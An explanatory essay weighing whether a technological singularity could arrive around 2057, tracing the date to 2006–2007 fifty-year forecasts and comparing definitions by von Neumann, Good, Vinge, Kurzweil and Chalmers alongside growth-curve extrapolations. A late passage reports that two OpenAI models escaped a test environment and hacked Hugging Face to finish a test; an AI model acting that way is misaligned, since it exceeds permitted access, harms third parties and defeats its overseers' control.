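# Will a technological singularity arrive around 2057? The fifty-year forecast and the evidence for and against it

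## Where the date 2057 comes from

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technological change becomes so fast, or so alien, that earlier expectations about human life no longer apply. In most versions, machines become more intelligent than people and then help design still better machines. In some, people also join their brains and bodies to the machines. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the function here is the rate of progress.

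The year 2057 is fifty years after 2007, and around 2007 many scientists and journalists were making forecasts for exactly fifty years ahead. A few of them expected a singularity, or something close to one, within that time. The year is not derived from a theory, and no well-known futurist seems to have chosen it as the date for the singularity.

Forecasters often date one event while their readers remember another. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do essentially all intellectual work as well as people can. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) define superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans in nearly every field that matters. A singularity usually comes later still. In the version that IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* describes, it begins shortly after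 engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence, and new generations of machines then follow one another in weeks or days. So someone who expects human-level AI by 2057 may not expect a singularity by then.

Forecasts of this kind are often given as a median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. A pollster can get a date for a group by taking the middle one of everyone's 50% years. Müller and Bostrom did this with AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and got 2040 for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The mean of the same answers was 2081, because some people chose very distant years and nobody could balance them by choosing a year in the past.

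### Why fifty years

The plainest early statement linking the singularity to a fifty-year span appeared in the March–April 2006 issue of *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society. In *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Patrick Tucker introduced an article by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who did most to popularise the idea and who had recently published *The Singularity Is Near*. Tucker wrote that people would build more and more computer processes into their bodies until they became "machine-based, virtually immortal", and that this would happen "within the next 50 years", or by 2056.

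The line printed above Kurzweil's own article, though, refers to a radical evolution of the human species in the next 40 years, which fits his actual date of 2045 much better. Tucker was probably rounding up. "Within fifty years" also gives only a latest date, and an event in 2045 would come eleven years before it, so the phrase doesn't mean that "the singularity will arrive around 2057."

Fifty was the natural number to round to because two fiftieth anniversaries fell in 2006. The Dartmouth Summer Research Project, which people often treat as the start of AI as a field, took place in 1956, and the British magazine *New Scientist* launched the same year. The organisers of both anniversaries planned to follow a look back over the past fifty years with a look forward over the next fifty.

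Dartmouth College held its celebration, AI@50, on 13–15 July 2006. Its full title included the words "The Next 50 Years", and the organisers asked veterans of the 1956 project what AI would be like in 2056. They did not agree at all:

- John McCarthy, who is credited with the phrase "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI likely by 2056 but not assured.
- Oliver Selfridge expected computers that plan more and have something like feelings, but that still fall short of human level.
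- Trenchard More thought machines very unlikely ever to match the human imagination.
- Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and worried more about the politics of who would control such technology.

Kurzweil was also there, and said people could be confident that an AI able to pass the Turing test would exist within 25 years. A machine passes this test if a person who converses with it cannot tell it from a human. Many in the room disagreed with Kurzweil.

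### The AI@50 poll

Participants at the conference also used wireless voting devices to answer multiple-choice questions, including twelve on the first day. The organisers did not publish the results, and for years only fragments circulated. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, could report two percentages in its summary, *AI@50 Survey*, but not the number of people who had voted. Müller and Bostrom later got the figures from the organisers and published some of them. In one question, participants chose the earliest date at which they thought machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence.

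| Answer | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | 5% | 6 |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 3 |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 14 |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 50 |
| Never | 41% | 50 |

Of the 123 voters, 23 expected it to happen within fifty years, by 2056, 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 50 said it would never happen. The median vote was "more than 50 years".

That is a cold reception for a fifty-year singularity, from an audience that included prominent AI researchers and every living participant of the 1956 project. But the poll is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts passes on two warnings from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. One is that many of the voters were probably students; DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend, and the published totals do not separate their votes from the professors'. (It is not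 obvious that a professor guesses better than a student at a range of fifty years, but the poll is not a clean sample of expert opinion either way.)

Muehlhauser's other warning, about the wording, seems to matter more. Some voters may have taken "every other aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. The phrase suited the occasion because it echoes the conjecture in the original 1956 proposal that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence, but it sets a very high bar for a forecasting question. A voter could expect machines to outdo people at every paid job by 2040 and still consistently press "never".

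Answers to two other questions from the same day suggest that voters balked at the word "every". Asked when scientists would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, 44 of 89 voters said within fifty years or that they already did. For the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, 51 of 110 gave one of those answers. So close to half the voters thought that by 2056 people would know enough about the brain to simulate human thought, while fewer than a fifth thought machines would simulate all of human intelligence by then. The number of voters changed from question to question, so nobody can match individual answers, but the wording is still the most likely explanation for the difference.

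### Superhuman machines and new bodies by 2056

For its anniversary issue in November 2006, *New Scientist* published short comments by more than 70 scientists on the next half-century, as the weblog Boing Boing reported in *New Scientist's 50 year forecast* (2006). One of them came close to forecasting a singularity. Frank Wilczek, who had won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, wrote that engineers would bring light and electron spin into three-dimensional, self-assembling computers, and that after that "machines with superhuman intelligence will become common". Wilczek gave no year, but the issue looked fifty years ahead. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published an approving post, *Brilliant minds forecast nanotechnology*, that listed superhuman machine intelligence among the things scientists were forecasting "for 2056".

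*Eric Horvitz forecasts the future* (2006), from the same collection, is more restrained than Wilczek's entry. Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft Research, expected automated reasoning systems that people would perceive as "intelligent" and that would help them do their jobs, learn and make decisions. He also expected robotic scientists to formulate and test theories, and to have made several world-changing breakthroughs by mid-century. That is a large claim, but the machines in his forecast are companions to human scientists, and he did not predict a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

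Many of the bold forecasts in the issue were about the body. The Mail & Guardian's *2056* (2007) quoted Ellen Heber-Katz of the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, who said that "within 50 years whole-body replacement will be routine" and that doctors would be regrowing fingers within five to ten years. Bruce Lahn, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, expected surgeons to order made-to-measure organs grown in pigs, though probably not brains. Richard Miller, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, foresaw centenarians as vigorous as sixty-year-olds were then. These forecasts are about biology and hardly involve merging with machines. If they came true, people would be healthier and live longer but would still be recognisably human.

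These forecasts don't amount to a probability. Each contributor wrote one paragraph, mostly about their own field, and people writing for an anniversary issue get little credit for predicting that little will change. The psychologist Steven Pinker declined to make a prediction. "This is an invitation to look foolish," he said, and UPI, in *Scientists look into crystal balls* (2006), called him probably the wisest of the group.

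Two months later the same exercise reached television, and the new year moved the target from 2056 to 2057. The Discovery Channel's *2057*, which premiered on 28 January 2007, was a docu-drama intended to show life in fifty years based on current trends. Its three episodes were "The Body", "The City" and "The World". According to the educational video site CosmoLearning, "The Body" covered intelligent clothing, robotic surgery, organs built from scratch and medical advances that would extend people's lives. The other two featured driverless cars, humanoid robots in every household and a space elevator. Neither superintelligence nor a singularity appears in the episode descriptions. Anyone who remembers the programme as forecasting a singularity in 2057 has probably combined its title with Kurzweil's idea.

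Its presenter, Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City University of New York, would have been an odd choice for that message anyway. In *Parallel universes, the Matrix, and superintelligence* (2003), an interview on Kurzweil's website, he said that implants able to reach the central nervous system probably would not exist for at least a century, well past 2057. He expected robots as smart as mice, perhaps dogs and cats, within a few decades, and thought Moore's law would probably collapse within twenty years.

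Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years while the price of computers halves, as IBM explains in *What is the technological singularity?*. This trend, though not a law of nature, is a large part of why a fifty-year forecast could sound both extravagant and respectable. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies the number of transistors by about 34 million. Kaku often quotes a faster version, in which computing power doubles every eighteen months, which would multiply it by roughly 11 billion over the same period.

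Kaku was unsure about the singularity, although people sometimes describe him as a disbeliever. When the 2003 interviewer asked whether he disagreed with Kurzweil about using tiny robots to copy and upload the brain within decades, he answered "Not necessarily" and said nanotechnology was too primitive for anyone to tell. In September 2010 Big Think asked him whether he believed in the coming singularity. "So my answer is I don't know," Kaku said, because projecting Moore's law forward involves vast uncertainties. He found it conceivable that people might build machines as smart as themselves by the end of the century, but a few sentences later he said machines would probably be as smart as monkeys by then. Both estimates are for a time about four decades after 2057.

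### Where the year itself turns up

One piece that does mention the singularity and 2057 together is a fictional memoir that The Saturday Evening Post published in 2016. Its narrator turns 100 in 2057 with the energy, strength and looks of a 40-year-old. Robots the size of blood cells have cleaned out his arteries and killed his cancers early, he talks to his digital assistant by thought, and he expects to live to about 150. He is much like the *New Scientist* centenarian, with the addition of technology Kurzweil describes.

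In the story, 2057 is only the year of the narrator's birthday. The singularity happened in 2045, and the narrator recalls that predictions had ranged from 2030 to 2060. Yet he reports in 2057 that artificial intelligence is "approaching human capacity, but we're not there yet". Both can be true because an introductory note treats the singularity as the moment when computing power exceeds the capacity of the human brain, and a computer could presumably do that without being as intelligent as a person.

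In about 2022, the forecast on Metaculus for a demanding kind of human-level AI was mid-2057. Metaculus is an online platform that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast and scores the users on their accuracy. The forecast was for a single system that can pass a two-hour test against examiners trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a car from instructions, and explain what it is doing. A year later, the forecast was October 2031, as The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

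This forecast comes closest to a reasoned basis for 2057, but it offers little support for that date. The forecasters were predicting when human-level AI would arrive, not a singularity, and their date was never firm, since it moved by about 26 years in twelve months.

### The two dates that people do defend

Most futurists who have given their own date for the singularity have chosen one before 2057. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in a lecture at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," he said, as quoted in the magazine Maisonneuve (2010), and the human era would end shortly after. That meant superhuman intelligence would be possible by 2023. Vinge is usually associated with the year 2030, though *Future Studies can have great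 relevance to economics*, a blog essay, gives his prediction as some time before 2030.

Kurzweil has two dates that people often mix up. The first is 2029, for an AI that can do everything any human can do. The second is 2045, for the singularity, when in Kurzweil's words "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by joining human minds to AI. He has held to the 2045 date since at least his 2005 book. The host of the Lex Fridman Podcast introduced him as still holding to it in a 2022 interview, *Ray Kurzweil*, and his 2024 book repeats both years.

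The 2057 date is 27 years later than Vinge's limit and 12 years later than Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil's singularity depends on people putting machines in their brains. Someone who accepts the rest of his argument, but thinks human bodies will take up new technology a little more slowly than he expects, could reach 2057 by assuming a 12-year delay.

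## What would count as a singularity

A twelve-year delay gives 2057 only for Kurzweil's kind of singularity. Other writers have used the word for at least three other events, some of which could happen without any change to human bodies. These events would leave different evidence, so the observations needed to say in 2057 that the singularity had arrived depend on which event is meant.

### Four meanings

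The oldest meaning is about the speed of change. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. In an obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) described in one sentence a conversation they had had about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no smooth extension to that point. If von Neumann meant the term technically, he was thinking of a point where past behaviour stops being a guide, and progress would not have to become infinite.

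In this sense, a singularity has happened once change is so fast that well-informed people cannot foresee the main features of ordinary life even a short time ahead, and existing ways of living break down. Dated forecasts could show this. Suppose forecasters in 2030 can roughly predict how people will work and govern themselves ten years later, forecasters in 2045 can manage only three years, and by 2057 nobody can manage six months. Careers, degrees and mortgages all depend on planning much further ahead than that. Ulam's sentence gives no cut-off, so somebody would have to choose one. A few bad guesses would prove little. Ulam recalls that von Neumann foresaw the events leading to the Second World War remarkably well, but afterwards thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and it never came.

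I. J. Good, a British statistician, described a different event in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core sense of the word. He separates it from a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. (He accepts that the laws of physics probably rule out the infinite version.)

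To identify an intelligence explosion, an observer would need to see several successive machines, not just a single brilliant one. Each would have to do most of the design work on the next, and the improvements would have to not fade away. A laboratory could settle this from its records of who or what did the design, how much better the new system was, and how long the work took. It might well know the answer years before anyone outside did.

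Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that a singularity requires the creation of a greater-than-human mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and he thought von Neumann had meant only normal progress. Without superhuman minds, he expected people to get more technical riches than they could absorb, but he did not count that as a singularity. Once something more intelligent than people was driving events, human experience would no longer be a guide. He thought science fiction writers had noticed this first, as "an opaque wall across the future" that kept moving closer to the present.

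Showing that Vinge's singularity had happened would partly require evidence of a superhuman mind. Exam results would not be enough, since Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He plainly doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. The most convincing evidence would therefore be work, across most fields, that the best human experts could not do even with far more time.

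The other kind of evidence would be that forecasts fail once such a mind exists. If engineers built one and life carried on much as people expected, only half of Vinge's definition would be met, though he would presumably still have called it a singularity. He also listed earlier symptoms, such as automation replacing people in higher and higher-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment. These are weaker evidence, since ordinary progress could cause them too.

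Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the merger of humans and machines. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001), a talk given four years before *The Singularity Is Near* came out, describes robots the size of blood cells that would enter the brain through its capillaries and interact with its neurons. A person would then have a million times the brain's hundred trillion connections. Kurzweil also spoke of change so rapid that it would look like a rupture in human history, but he described life after it in detail, so he was not using Vinge's meaning.

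This singularity will have happened when a large share of people do most of their thinking with machinery joined to their brains and can do things that nobody could do before. Researchers could count those people and test their abilities. Kurzweil also estimated the capacity of all human brains together at about 10^26 calculations per second and expected machines to overtake it around 2030. That milestone is easy to confuse with the merger, but machines could reach it without being joined to anyone's brain. Researchers could check it by adding up the capacity of the world's computers.

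People can even agree on what will happen but disagree on whether to call it a singularity. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-inspired computing company Numenta, gave his view in *The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum special report that also included pieces by Zorpette and Horgan (2008). He expected machines more intelligent than humans, possibly quite soon, but said there would be no singularity because there would be no runaway growth in intelligence. Hawkins was therefore denying a singularity as Good defined it but predicting one as Vinge did, or at least the half of it that Vinge cared about most.

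### Three levels of machine intelligence

Good's and Vinge's meanings both pass through several levels of machine intelligence, and Chalmers gives each level a name:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. This is close to what the previous section called human-level AI.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

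A machine could easily be a superintelligence by Müller and Bostrom's definition and still fall well short of the standard set by the mouse.

Chalmers argues that AI will come "before long", AI+ "soon after", and AI++ soon after AI+, unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later steps, but chose decades to be cautious.

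The meaning of "2057" depends heavily on the gaps between human-level AI, AI+ and superintelligence, so disagreements about the date are often disagreements about the gaps. Suppose each gap is fifteen years. If human-level AI arrives in 2057, AI+ follows in 2072 and superintelligence in 2087. If superintelligence arrives in 2057, human-level AI has to exist in 2027. With gaps of one year, the three dates would be 2055, 2056 and 2057, and it would hardly matter which stage a forecaster meant.

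In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Human-level AI in 2057 would fit that estimate easily, but superintelligence in 2057 would fit less easily unless the steps after human-level AI were quick.

Vinge's singularity comes with AI+ or its human equivalent. Good's covers the whole rise from AI+ to superintelligence, which must be rapid. In a later reply to commentaries on his article, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence" as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. If the rise from AI+ to superintelligence took three hundred years, it would not be a singularity in this sense, even though it would produce superintelligence.

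### Vinge's five routes

This leaves open whether the superhuman mind has to be a computer. In 1993 Vinge listed four ways such a mind could arise. "Signs of the Singularity", his 2008 essay for the IEEE Spectrum special report, listed five, and he expected the singularity to come from some combination of them.

| Route | What becomes superhuman | Do bodies have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Computers that run superhuman AI | No |
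| Intelligence amplification | People working through human-computer interfaces | Only if the interface goes inside the body |
| Biomedical | People whose brains work better | Yes |
| Internet | Humanity together with its networks, computers and databases | No |
| Digital Gaia | The network of processors embedded in everyday objects | No |

Only the biomedical route always involves a change to the body, and that change might be as mild as the effect of a drug. Vinge's near-term example of an interface was a wearable display in front of the eyes, linked to internet search and mathematical tools, that would give its user "a kind of synthetic intuition" about their surroundings.

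In 1993, Vinge had discussed deeper connections to the brain. He thought that a link carrying just 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims, and that plugging into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second. Connecting to the optic nerve would require a huge number of electrodes, placed very precisely. Adding a high-bandwidth connection to the brain's existing pathways would be even harder, and he wondered whether the hardware might have to be present while an embryo's brain was forming. He proposed trying this in animals. If human enhancement did have to start before birth, the first enhanced people would need to be born by the late 2030s to be adults in 2057.

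Vinge nevertheless thought in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He may have been wrong about that. The objection that human bodies take up technology slowly applies to the biomedical route on his list and to interfaces that go under the skin, but slow uptake of implants would not delay the AI route.

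### Four test cases

In one possible 2057, AI systems in data centres outdo the best people at every kind of intellectual work, while human bodies are much as they were in 2007. Vinge's superhuman mind then exists, and Good's explosion has probably happened too, provided the systems design their own successors. Kurzweil's merger has not happened, because human bodies have barely changed. Whether this is a singularity in von Neumann's sense depends on what the AI does. People can still plan their lives if it mostly proves theorems and proposes medicines that then spend ten years in trials, but they probably can't if it runs most companies and writes most laws.

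People with enhanced brains might appear before any standalone machine is superhuman, as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, expected. Vinge would count this as a singularity, since two of his routes are ways of improving people. Kurzweil would count it if enough people had joined their brains to machines. A gene edit or a pill that made people brilliant would therefore meet Vinge's definition but not Kurzweil's, because it wouldn't merge people with machines.

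Good's definition refers to a machine, so an enhanced human does not literally meet it. Chalmers extends the definition by counting people with brain implants as artificial, so that an intelligent enough person with an implant is an AI+. He also fixes the standard of "human" intelligence at its current level. Otherwise, enhanced people would raise the standard as they improved and could never exceed it. He suspects that enhancement would be "at best a first stage", because a biological core probably limits how fast a brain can run.

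A third possibility is that progress speeds up for ten years and then levels off. During those ten years, nobody could distinguish it from the start of a much longer acceleration. For Good and Vinge, the level progress reaches before it flattens matters most. Vinge described a low plateau when he imagined the signs that no singularity was coming. Hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the design work. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. Diminishing returns could also produce a low plateau. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that yields 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. That series levels off only about 21% above where it began.

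In the high version, the machines reach superintelligence in the ninth year and then run into physical limits. This meets both Good's and Vinge's definitions, since neither requires progress to continue forever. Either version might count under von Neumann's definition. Forecasters would fail for a decade and then recover, so the answer would depend on whether the old way of life had survived. For Kurzweil, it would depend on how many people had merged with machines before progress slowed. A burst that began in 2050 would still be going in 2057, so anyone judging that year whether it was a singularity would have to guess.

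In the last case, the singularity happens but people can't agree that it did. Vinge credited Brooks with the idea that people might not notice it. Vinge thought the internet route would leave the most room for argument, since nobody could point to a superhuman being. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because everyday objects would behave so oddly. He also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would be obvious to everyone. In a passage of the 2008 essay that Gizmodo quoted, researchers finally get an experiment right and the result transforms the world in hours.

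Brooks wrote in the same special report that "the singularity will be a period, not an event", with machines improving generation by generation. He accepted that some kind of human-level AI might already exist on Google's servers without anyone knowing. At a conference in 2007 he had asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its network, and the answer was no.

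People are now having the argument that Vinge imagined. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured economists and officials at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Introducing the text in his newsletter, he called it "evident we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, *Import AI 477*, 2026). In November Kahn reported that Silicon Valley's leaders thought the turning point had come (*Welcome to the singularity*, 2026).

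These claims are about different things. ABC News described the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, which is close to Good's meaning. That claim could be checked against design records. Kahn described a point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up, which is von Neumann's meaning. That could be checked against dated forecasts. Clark pointed to AI working at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. He told his audience to expect rapid change and discussed how humanity could share the benefits, so he evidently did not think prediction had already failed. None of the three accounts depends on anyone putting a machine in their brain, so if a singularity began in 2026, it was not the merger of humans and machines.

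Days before Altman spoke, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them complete the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported an expert's view that the breach did not prove Altman's claim. That seems right under all four meanings. The hack was alarming evidence that models can act on their own and get past security, but a system can do both without designing a better successor or surpassing people in most other fields.

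Accounts of the singularity differ on whether it could happen without everyone noticing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has suggested that it is plainly visible in our past, in vast systems that calculate constantly but are not intelligent. A writer in The New Atlantis admired the idea but rejected it: "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." (In theology, an eschaton is the end of the world or of history.) That objection is fair if the singularity is Vinge's transformation in a matter of hours, but it works less well against Kurzweil's version, which some people could miss entirely. Kurzweil said that those who choose to stay biological "really won't notice it", except that machines will seem to them like extraordinarily capable servants.

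### Two people who both say 2057

In 2006, Tucker and Wilczek both looked fifty years ahead, but Tucker's forecast was about people with computers in their bodies, and Wilczek's was about superhuman machines. Moving both forecasts a year later would date them to 2057, but they would still describe different events, so a shared date can mean little.

Tucker's forecast depends on surgery, implants and the number of people who want them, while Wilczek's depends on computers. Public dislike of brain implants could delay Tucker's date by decades, but Wilczek's would not change even if implants never caught on. In terms of Chalmers's steps, Wilczek's forecast requires machines that are at least AI+ by 2057, whereas Tucker's could in principle come true without any standalone machine reaching human level. Neither forecast requires an intelligence explosion, so someone who used "singularity" to mean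 Good's explosion could also predict one for 2057 and think the other two forecasts described something else.

If superhuman AI existed in 2057 but people were still ordinary and ageing, Wilczek would have been right and Tucker wrong. The reverse would be true if nearly everyone had a machine in their head but no machine could match these people by itself.

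## Dates read off growth curves

Unlike Tucker and Wilczek, some forecasters have tried to calculate a date from data. They fit a curve to something that has been growing for a long time, such as the computing power a dollar buys or the size of the world economy, and extend the curve into the future.

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, but it is still finite, and no year on the curve differs in kind from any other. To get a date from the curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and find the year the curve crosses it.

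A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a specific date because its doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time. If one doubling takes 16 years, the next 8, the next 4 and so on, all of them together take 32 years. Mathematicians call the point where the curve reaches infinity a finite-time singularity.

Kurzweil uses a curve that lies between these two, a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

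| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | Does it reach infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays the same | No |
| Double exponential | Shrinks by about the same percentage each year | No |
| Hyperbolic | Shrinks in proportion to the time left | Yes, on a definite date |

### Kurzweil's argument for 2045

Critics sometimes accuse Kurzweil of extrapolating progress to infinity, but he doesn't. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that growth rates would stay finite, and would merely become so steep before the middle of the century that progress would look vertical to people without enhancements. His date needs four things to be true:

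1. The computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling, even when one technology for making computers runs out.
2. Researchers can estimate the computing power of a human brain.
3. Once the hardware is good enough, the software follows within a few years.
4. The total crosses a threshold high enough to count as a singularity by 2045.

In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time for computing at about a year. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over when silicon chips could no longer keep up this pace, just as engineers had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each generation of technology helps to build the next. More money also meant that far more people were working on improvements, since the computer industry had grown from a handful of projects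 in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year in revenue by 2005. Kurzweil thinks the doubling time itself gets shorter for these reasons.

He put the brain's capacity at about 10^16 calculations per second, which for ten billion people comes to the 10^26 in his earlier talk. He expected supercomputers to have the hardware to match one brain by about 2010, and personal computers to do so by about 2020.

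Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade. He called computing capacity an enabling factor and accepted that it alone does not determine how intelligent a machine is.

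The 2045 date depends on an arbitrary threshold, the point at which a single year's production of new computing would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected machines to overtake all human brains combined earlier, around 2030. A billion-fold increase is about thirty doublings, so going from parity in 2030 to a billion-fold lead in 2045 takes one doubling every six months. At that pace, a million-fold lead would have given 2040, and a trillion-fold lead 2050.

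The threshold method works well when the threshold is known. One of Kurzweil's examples is the human genome. In 1990, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics among them doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. But one ten-thousandth needs only about 13 doublings to become the whole. The genome had a known length, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how much computing a singularity takes.

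He also wrote that the world was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on how the axes are scaled. A chart that ended in 1985 would also have shown a bend.

### What a delay to 2057 would mean

Suppose, for simplicity, that computing per dollar doubles every year and reaches the threshold in 2045. It will then have doubled forty times since 2005, growing by a factor of about a trillion. If Kurzweil underestimated the threshold by twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,000, the date moves to 2057.

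An error of 4,000-fold sounds like a blunder, but it would not be a strange one here. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by more than that, mostly because nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry a simulation has to copy. With yearly doublings, each tenfold error costs only 3.3 years. (This is why defenders of the method don't worry much about the exact figure for the brain.)

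The date also moves to 2057 if the threshold was right but the doublings came more slowly. Forty doublings would then take 52 years instead of 40, or 1.3 years each instead of the one he assumed. That is a much more ordinary mistake, since the usual version of Moore's law is slower still, with a doubling every two years.

| Time per doubling | Forty doublings from 2005 end in |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2045 |
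| 15.6 months | 2057 |
| 18 months | 2065 |
| 24 months | 2085 |

Kurzweil's assumption that the doubling time shrinks changes these results a lot. If it falls smoothly from twelve months in 2005 to six months in 2045, which is roughly what his milestones imply, about 58 doublings fit into those forty years. If it stays at twelve months, 58 doublings take until 2063. Someone who accepts his starting point, threshold and initial doubling time, but not the speed-up, would therefore expect computers to reach the threshold six years after 2057.

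If the doublings do speed up, a mistake about the requirement moves the date less. Nearly 27 more doublings would take place between 2045 and 2057, so the date would slip to 2057 only if the true requirement were about 100 million times his estimate.

All of this assumes that computing is the bottleneck. Kurzweil has a separate, slower curve for technical change in general, whose pace he says doubles every decade. That curve gives about 310 years' worth of progress by 2045 and about 740 by 2057, measured at the pace of 2000. So if the singularity has to wait for general technical progress, such as new surgery or new materials, the date moves to 2057 if he underestimated the work by a factor of only 2.4. This is by far the easiest way to reach 2057 from his premises.

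### Objections to the extrapolation

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, denies that technological progress is speeding up. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) compares his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during those years. Nordmann was born in 1956, and the main new technology he had seen was the computer. He thinks people who believe in acceleration have misread a chart of productivity that rises steeply from about 1750, and that the rise shows the spread of capitalism.

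Readers replied with long lists of changes since the 1950s, including container shipping, pacemakers, MRI scanners and satellite navigation. Neither side seems able to win this argument, because the result depends on which inventions they count and how they weight them. One reader argued more convincingly that a history of acceleration would support the idea of a singularity but isn't necessary for it. On this view, a singularity depends on whether people can put together enough computing power to make an AI that improves itself.

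Nordmann argues more convincingly that Moore's law doesn't carry over to medicine or brain science just because those fields use chips. The law held for so long partly because chip makers adopted it as a road map and spent enormous sums to keep up with it, and they always expected physical limits to end it. A chip that runs many blood tests on a single drop will give doctors a lot of data, he says, but they need advances in pathology and physiology before they can do much with it. This counts against Kurzweil's merger, which depends on biology advancing as fast as computing, but it matters much less for a singularity that happens inside computers.

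Theodore Modis, a physicist, thinks the curve will flatten. Kurzweil's book charts turning points in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with the gaps between them steadily shrinking. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists by different people to show that he had not picked the events to suit himself, and he used Modis's work, which had reduced such lists to 28 milestones. But Modis concluded that the milestones fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, is steepest halfway up, and then levels off. He estimated that the world was near the steepest part around the turn of the century and that big changes would come less often from then on.

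An S-curve is very hard to recognise from its lower half. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1% of its final level is only 1% below the matching exponential. If it is doubling every year at that stage, it will reach half its limit in less than seven years. So decades of data that closely fit an exponential don't rule out a limit quite close by.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that another takes over when it levels off, so the combined curve keeps rising. That did happen with the five kinds of computing hardware. A forecaster who extends this past pattern to 2045 is still assuming that someone will invent the next technology on time. The charts of turning points have another weakness. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so anybody's list gets crowded towards the end, and making the list longer doesn't fix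 this. A similar chart drawn in 1900 would probably have shown the gaps shrinking towards zero in about 1900.

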